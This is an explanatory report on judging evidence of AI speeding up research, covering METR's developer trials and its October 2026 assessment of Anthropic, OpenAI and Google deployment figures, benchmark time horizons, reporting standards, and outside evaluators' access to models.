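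Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting average time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Because the trial had only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The confidence interval comes close to zero, but not to the 20% saving the developers thought they had made. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge how AI affects their own work than that AI slowed them down by any particular amount. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take agreed fairly well with the actual times, with correlations of about 0.6, so they weren't bad at estimating in general.

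Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for the output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the unreliability of the AI and the developers' deep knowledge of their own code. A programmer who already knows where a fault is has less to gain from a tool that helps to find it. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to people starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

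### Why the repeat was hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
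|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates had moved in AI's favour, but both new intervals include zero. The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably kept others away. METR's update reports that 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

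Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each. Across all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. Assigning tasks by coin flip still ensures a fair comparison on the submitted tasks, but the trial can't measure AI's effect on the tasks the developer held back.

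Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. If they gave up mainly on the long ones, the average time without AI came out too low, which made AI look less useful. Task times were hard to measure too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was busy. A developer who worked on two tasks at once for two hours and recorded two hours for each would have counted the same two hours twice.

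Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks once they had agents, or produced work of a different quality, such as code with more documentation or tests. Measuring only time misses these changes, so in a later survey METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (how valuable a worker, team or manager would find the work). A programmer who uses AI to write a tool that nobody needed finishes the task faster but produces little of value.

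METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than its estimates, because the people and tasks missing from its data were those AI would have helped most. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That may well be right, but it depends heavily on interviews and on the argument about missing tasks, since the measured times are also compatible with no speed-up.

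### Two models on one fixed task

As an alternative, METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR also considered giving everyone the same task, as in the Copilot trial.

METR tried a version of the fixed-task design in November 2026 and reported it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning, which is additional training that adapts an existing model. METR randomly assigned each participant to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight, so they were about 1.8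 times as fast (8/4.4).

This design avoids the worst problems of the earlier trial because nobody has to give up AI and nobody chooses the task. But it measures the advantage of one model over another, not of using AI at all. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down on this task, part of the 1.8 would only offset that slowdown.

The method is also sensitive to how progress slows over the eight hours. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped improving after five hours, the Fable 5 group would have reached the same result only 5/4.4 = 1.14 times as fast, but the calculation would still give 1.8. Readers therefore need to see how both groups progressed over time, not just when one caught up with the other's final result.

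The pilot's most serious limitation is that it used only one task. Adding participants would make the estimate for that task more precise, but it wouldn't show whether researchers would be 1.1, 1.8 or 5 times as productive on another. The task also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the result, whereas Epoch AI found models weaker at open-ended work such as designing experiments. The pilot is good evidence that the method works and that the newer model helped considerably on this task, but weak evidence that researchers in general became 1.8 times as productive.

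Even a reliable speed-up in coding would not speed up all of a researcher's work by the same factor. In a note from July, METR (2026) models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else. If coding took up a share β of the researcher's time before AI, and AI makes it *g* times as fast, then total output grows by a factor of

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

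Here σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. If σ is 0, code is useful only with a matching amount of other work, such as thinking up experiments. If σ is 2, a researcher can replace some of that work with more code, perhaps by running many experiments instead of reasoning about which one to run.

If a researcher spent half their time coding and coding becomes 1.8 times as fast, their output grows by a factor of 1.29 when σ is 0 and 1.4 when σ is 2, so σ matters little. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the factors are 1.8 and 5.5. METR tries a range of values because nobody knows the right one for AI research. As AI gets better at coding, forecasts of overall research progress depend more on σ, which coding trials don't measure.

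### People who are still learning the tool

METR's second trial lost many of the keenest users of AI. Anthropic excluded such users on purpose from the trial reported in *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). It recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its agent Claude Code. Over six months, those 400 started 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers.

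The trial doesn't settle whether the agent led to more research, because starting a project is easier than finishing one and six months is short for a paper in social science. It also measured the effect of offering people a tool, which is usually smaller than the effect of using it. Among those given access, 34% used AI to clean data, compared with 25% of the control group, and the gaps for data analysis and for checking results were similar. For each of these tasks, most people in both groups did not use AI, so the averages include many people whose work on these steps had not changed.

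Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. Those who had adopted them before the trial produced more research than those who had not, and an AI grader rated their work more highly. They may have had more practice with the tool, or they may already have been more productive researchers. Only the trial's random assignment can separate the effect of the tool from differences between the people who choose it, and it covers only newcomers.

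Inexperience with the tool may not explain METR's 2025 result, however. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons involve very few people and can't show what happens after hundreds of hours.

A longer trial would give people more time to learn, but its results would be more out of date when they were published. METR published its first trial in July 2025, and seven months later it believed that developers were gaining more from AI than that trial had shown. By the time METR published the fixed-task pilot, Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. A trial that lasts for years may also end up with few people in its control group who still work without coding agents. Among the quantitative social scientists in Anthropic's surveys, regular use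 of these agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026.

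## Reading deployment data and single achievements

Deployment data arrive sooner than trial results because workplace software already records how much people use a system, how often they correct it and which tasks it finishes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a sequel with the same main title (18 November) report all three for the company's own researchers, who hand much of their daily work to coding agents.

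Usage figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts OpenAI's August figure of 3.1 workdays into 24.8 agent-hours for each human workday, often with several agents running at once. These figures measure running time, so ten hours spent on a dead end add as much to the total as ten hours spent on a discovery.

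Corrections and completed tasks are better evidence of ability. In the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November report counts tasks that agents finished without intervention. Their share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, but Fortune (2026) took them for the time the agents needed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents wrote one kind of code without help 25% of the time, and mistakenly concluded that they fail 75% of such tasks. Some of that 75% may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

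### Why use differs from ability

Researchers decide which tasks to give an agent, and they learn from experience what it does well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved code for running finished models for users. At these rates, a team that hands over 30 monitoring tasks and 70 of these coding tasks would see an overall success rate of 41%. If the team later hands over 60 and 40, the rate rises to 57%, although the agents are no better than before.

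Harder tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI's researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, and an agent may show no gain if its tasks get harder as it improves. Grouping tasks by how long they take a human only partly solves this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI cautions that the rise from 23% to 46% does not isolate a change in capability.

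People's use of AI also lags behind what it can do, because people and organisations need time to adapt. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Some jobs have more work for agents to do, but an almost tenfold difference within one company suggests that habit matters too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), notes that such frictions make it unclear how much improved benchmark results raise productivity.

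Sometimes an increase in ability reduces use. On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59.2%. Someone with only the usage records might have concluded that the model was a disappointment.

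Employment figures measure AI's ability even less directly. OpenAI's tally of staff effort on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, while agents were taking on more research. The company links the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Layoffs are just as ambiguous, because a firm may cut jobs in the hope that AI will do the work, or blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway.

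Companies also choose what to publish. When OpenAI presented examples of GPT‑5 helping scientists, it called them "curated illustrations" and said they were not a systematic sample. InfoQ's *Google Optimizes Agent Development Kit's 200K-line Python Codebase Overnight* (2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced two accepted improvements. One cut a software package's load time by 21%. That is useful work, but readers can't judge how useful such runs are in general without knowing how many others produced nothing.

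Statistics are open to the same kind of selection, because each company picks its own measure.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% (October 2026) | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without intervention |
| Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Share of AI research and development work, weighted by human working time, in which Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under supervision |
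| Google DeepMind | About 88% (reported October 2026) | Code changes for which a person still had to steer or contribute |

The Google figure comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and the Anthropic figure, which relies partly on Claude's own ratings, comes from The Rundown AI. The percentages for OpenAI (46%), Anthropic (26%) and Google (12%) don't support a ranking of the companies. OpenAI's figure is the success rate on tasks that people handed over, so it could be 46% even if they handed over very little. Google's 88% counts a one-line hint the same as a complete rewrite, so AI may have done far more than 12% of the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some components of AI research but has not significantly accelerated the whole process.

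Chan and colleagues propose that companies track several measures together, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Their list includes how researchers spend their time and how often AI-made errors escape human review. Companies could show the commercially sensitive figures only to auditors or governments.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

On 21 November Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. For matching models, the time horizon at 80% success estimated from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's figure, which Naam took from the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

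Naam also gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the smaller ratios use the same internal horizons, the matching models had benchmark horizons of six to seven hours, so the choice of benchmark estimate changes the gap about fourfold.

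Both estimates are indirect. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. A model with an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would have a much longer 50% horizon, and in May METR had called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

The internal horizon of 12 minutes also looks surprisingly short for agents that finish nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's published October success rates for the two bands gives a rough check. The fit uses the geometric middle of each band, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as its task length. The log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are −0.16 in the shorter band and −0.62 in the longer one. They fall by 0.46 when task length doubles, so the slope *b* is 0.46.

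To reach 50%, where the log-odds are zero, tasks must be 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings shorter than 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours long. To reach 80%, they must be another 1.386/0.46 = 3 doublings shorter, or about 16 minutes long. The same calculation for March gives the first row of this table.

| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
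| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

So Naam's 12 minutes is about what one would expect from OpenAI's figures. But the table's estimate is fragile because it lies well below both bands. If the October success rate in the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, while the 50% horizon would have barely changed.

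The choice of threshold matters even more when measuring the rate of progress. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. The table also shows slow growth in the 80% horizon, by a factor of only 1.3 in seven months. Over the same period, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time reported for METR's new tasks.

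### Are the two horizons comparable?

METR and OpenAI may assign different lengths to the same task. METR times experts who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take and does not specify how well that person knows the code. If OpenAI's estimate describes an insider who works three times as fast as a newcomer, a task that METR would list at six hours would appear in OpenAI's data at two hours, and a 33-fold gap would shrink to 11-fold.

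Agents in deployment also get human help, whereas METR writes its tasks so that an agent has what it needs to complete them alone. A researcher may clarify vague instructions later or have a new idea halfway through, and each counts as an intervention. If half of all successes in the four-to-eight-hour band still involved an intervention in October, agents that finished 35% of the tasks alone finished 70% in total. For a manager who wants to leave agents unattended, 35% is the relevant figure, but 70% is closer to what a team gets from them in practice.

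Some research tasks are also impossible, and Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. An agent may be asked to repair a method that cannot work, whereas people have completed most of the tasks METR uses. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them. Agents' October success rates on the feasible tasks would then be 57.5% and about 44%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 44 minutes.

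Other differences may make the true gap larger. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge success and leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on freelance projects, it passed more than twice as many as human evaluators did. OpenAI's classifier may be lenient too. Researchers may also avoid giving an agent tasks they expect it to fail.

The ratio of 33 therefore doesn't measure how wrong METR's graph is, but the gap is probably real. The adjustments for faster insiders and impossible tasks are generous guesses, and together they would still leave a gap of about four times. The gap also appears at the 50% threshold, where a horizon of one working week on METR's new tasks is about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's data.

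Naam is right that a week-long horizon doesn't prove that an agent can take over a researcher's week. But it doesn't follow that the benchmark charts are wrong, since METR's tasks are mostly self-contained and have checkable answers. To compare agents with researchers on the same work, a company could take a random sample of tasks that its researchers completed themselves, give agents the same instructions, and have people grade both sets of results without knowing who produced them.

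Until someone does this, the wording of a claim matters a lot. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be true even if agents fail to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, because the claim is about what agents can do with direction, and a few good examples would be enough to support it.

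### What a single achievement proves

One of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations. But in October, agents at the same company finished fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The solution is evidence of what a system can do at its best, and the success rate is evidence of how dependable agents are in daily work.

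*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run in which four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. If this was the only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the team's chance of success runs from 2.5% to 100%. If there were unreported failures, the true chance is probably lower.

The paper is unusually clear about the conditions. The agents played on Easy difficulty, used a standard software library to control their characters, and wrote 2,783 programs without human intervention. They also died 605 times. Learning through repeated failure is acceptable in Minecraft because dead players come back to life, but it would be too risky for an agent in charge of a company's database.

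Mathematical proofs are stronger evidence because a computer can check the result. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to trust the agents or Anthropic. People only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it.

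Ordinary manuscripts offer less protection against errors than computer-checked proofs. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-readable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A proof checker would have rejected a proof that depended on such an error.

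But a checked proof doesn't show how many attempts the agents needed, how much the computing time cost, or how often the researcher helped agents that were stuck. The agents also had published mathematics to work from, because Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s. Their success shows that they can turn a very long and difficult human argument into a form a computer can check, which is a different skill from finding a new argument. To learn how reliably they do this, Anthropic could announce a list of theorems in advance and report the result, cost and human help for each one.

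Even a genuine result in biology can leave the main question open. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude.

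Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, as The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

The dispute is about where the idea came from, which no test of the enzymes can settle. It would help to see the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents, a full log of the search, and a list of the other leads the agents pursued. If the staff told the agents what kind of system to look for, the discovery would still be evidence that agents can search an enormous amount of data under human direction, but much weaker evidence that they can decide for themselves what is worth looking for.

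## Deciding whose results to trust

Outsiders could not settle the dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery because Anthropic held the instructions and the logs. Readers of most capability claims are in a similar position, since the company making the claim often ran the test, chose which results to publish and edited the report. Readers usually can't repeat the test, but they can check whether the report gives enough detail for someone else to find mistakes, and whether anyone outside the company has looked for them.

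### What a report should disclose

From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI reported SWE-bench Verified results on 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that passes 400 of 477 tasks scores 84%. On all 500, it would score between 80% and 85%, depending on how many of the 23 missing tasks it passed. Anthropic also changed the number of attempts it averaged over, from 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 25 for Opus 4.6 and back to 5 for Opus 4.7. None of these choices is dishonest, but a reader who doesn't know about them may mistake a change of method for progress.

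Several proposals would make such choices visible. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how its members test for dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for all kinds of results, which software fills in from public sources. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for outside evaluators. A proposal from May 2026 goes furthest and would have third parties run every benchmark that a company reports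 when it releases a model.

| What a reader needs | Why it matters | What the proposals offer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | The company may have tested a different model from the one it sells | McCaslin and colleagues require it; Reuel and colleagues link the various names for one model; the May proposal would test a near-copy of the release |
| Harness and elicitation effort | Poor tools or active safeguards can make a capable model look weak | McCaslin and colleagues want both described; the Frontier Model Forum advises telling refusals apart from inability; the May proposal would add a standard harness to the company's own |
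| Number of runs | One run may be lucky | McCaslin and colleagues require the number and a measure of uncertainty |
| Human comparison | "Above the human average" may mean above the average novice | McCaslin and colleagues ask who the people were and how they performed, or why there is no comparison |
| Failures | A company can publish only its best runs | McCaslin and colleagues ask what result would have disproved the conclusion; Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to be able to rerun tests |
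| Who could edit the text | An outside report may have passed through the company's lawyers | Reuel and colleagues label each result as the developer's or an outsider's; under the May proposal the tester would commit in advance to publishing |

McCaslin and colleagues' standard is the most detailed of these, but it covers only reporting, so a badly designed test could satisfy every item. The Frontier Model Forum pays more attention to design. Its members may compare a new model with one they already consider safe, test for a particular skill whose absence holds attackers back, or have novices simulate a large part of an attack with and without the model. The Forum also recommends separating the staff who test a model from those who develop it, but its report does not cover third-party assessment.

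The last row of the table is the weakest. McCaslin and colleagues' checklist has no item on who could change the text before publication, although this can matter as much as the number of runs. METR volunteered that OpenAI's lawyers had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Reuel and colleagues applied their format to nearly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt or the temperature. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the developers supplied none of these settings and the outsiders supplied only 16.6%. The software may have missed settings that companies disclosed elsewhere, but the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

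They also found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Many of these differences could come from different harnesses rather than mistakes. Still, readers usually have no second score to check the first against.

### What outsiders need, and why companies hesitate

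An outside evaluator can't learn much about a model with only an ordinary customer's access. Safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep the evaluator from running enough tests for a statistically meaningful result. Charnock and colleagues therefore distinguish access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine access and information into levels that they believe match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

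| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Evaluators send requests and read the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | They also see some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | They see all the internals and can train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

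Deeper access mainly helps evaluators find abilities that a simpler test would miss, but more time and context can also keep them from overstating a danger. Outside evaluators also catch simple errors. For example, METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one.

Companies have real reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. Their own staff know the model best and can start testing it during training, while outsiders arrive late. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider who sees the model's word probabilities can work out secrets such as its size, and one who has a version without safeguards could misuse it. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time just before a release. Some details of tests for biological weapons or hacking are too dangerous to publish, and some of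 the expertise belongs to people with security clearance, which most academics and non-profit staff lack. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries handle similar risks with document rooms, staff screening and temporary accounts, and that companies can let evaluators study a model through a controlled interface without handing it over. They concede that some technical tools are still too slow or awkward for wide use. If some details should not be published, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The public would then rely on the institute's word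 as well as the company's.

The strength of the objection depends on the test. The May 2026 proposal is for access a week before release, through the same kind of connection that customers use. That should be enough to rerun a coding benchmark, and it reveals few secrets. Designing a new test of a dangerous ability takes longer, and Charnock and colleagues list assessments of more than 20 working days. Lack of time and clearance is therefore a good reason to limit who examines the most sensitive abilities, but not to leave companies as the only source of ordinary benchmark scores.

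Independence also costs money. The May proposal favours non-profit testers with several funders, none of them indispensable, and no company representatives on their boards. Its model is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers at first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Taking part is voluntary, but safety ratings help sell cars. AI companies may have less to gain from a comparable test, since each can now choose the method that makes its model look best. Large customers could change that by refusing to buy untested models.

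### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It is a good case for these questions because the evaluators had far more access than usual and the public saw far less than they did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received permission to try them.

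Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the argument relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
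| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval is misleading on its own. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. METR said that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points the year after. If the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal rate was 13 points, the company is now working only about 1.5 times as fast as normal.

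The unreleased models' scores strengthen the case that AI progress has lastingly sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and was otherwise as fast as before. The unreleased models' scores make that argument hard to maintain. METR needed Anthropic's permission to publish them.

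METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It thought that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Staff had also estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence, which was sensible because the programmers in its 2025 trial had badly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

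A doubling of overall progress would nevertheless require a much larger speed-up of the researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If computing power supplied a share *s* of past progress and keeps growing at its old rate, then making overall progress *k* times as fast requires methods to improve

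(*k* − *s*)/(1 − *s*)

times as fast. If *s* is 0.4, for example, doubling progress requires methods to improve 2.7 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments do not speed up, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that figure, or about 7 times. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, which rises to perhaps 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

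The squaring makes METR's uncertainty matter much more. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. With the same *s*, the first requires researchers to work only about 2 times as fast, and the second about 19 times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, so the calculation can be no more reliable than the published estimate.

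### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI are also missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the information was commercially sensitive.

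Redactions do not always matter this much. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, the published report also had gaps, but Sato explained on METR's behalf that none of them affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic case, METR said that the redactions did affect the conclusions and that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR had secured the right to disclose this. Without that disclosure, readers could not have told a weak argument from a strong one with its best evidence removed.

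Several facts affect how much to trust that judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free tokens (free use of the models), mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. It has relied on access and tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon too, so a reputation for being difficult could also hurt its access to those companies.

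It is less clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred. A finding of rapid progress may please investors, and Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public. But the same finding also has drawbacks for the company, because its safety policy defines a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has.

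Access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August its public risk report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but anyone who read it without the private one would have underestimated how close the estimate was to two. METR, which had seen both versions, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

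A reader may reasonably conclude that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, since the published scores point that way under every analysis METR reported. The size of the increase is much less certain. The public evidence is compatible with anything from a slight increase to almost a tripling, and the figure of two depends on trusting METR's interpretation of evidence it could not publish. The 80% attributed to AI depends almost entirely on that trust. Full publication might not have settled the matter, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly says that better access to indicators would be valuable across the field, but that experts who start from different assumptions may interpret the same data differently.

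News reports left out some of these conditions. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the finding was restricted to well-specified tasks. METR considered the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and its estimate covers only one company.

### The Mythos Preview claim

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that the company would not release it generally. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. This limited the possible harm, but it also meant that most outsiders could not test the claim.

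In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about two hacking abilities. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it. With the login bug, finding the flaw means noticing that an empty password works, and exploiting it means using that to do harm, such as copying the customer records. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but considered the practical gain in finding them unclear.

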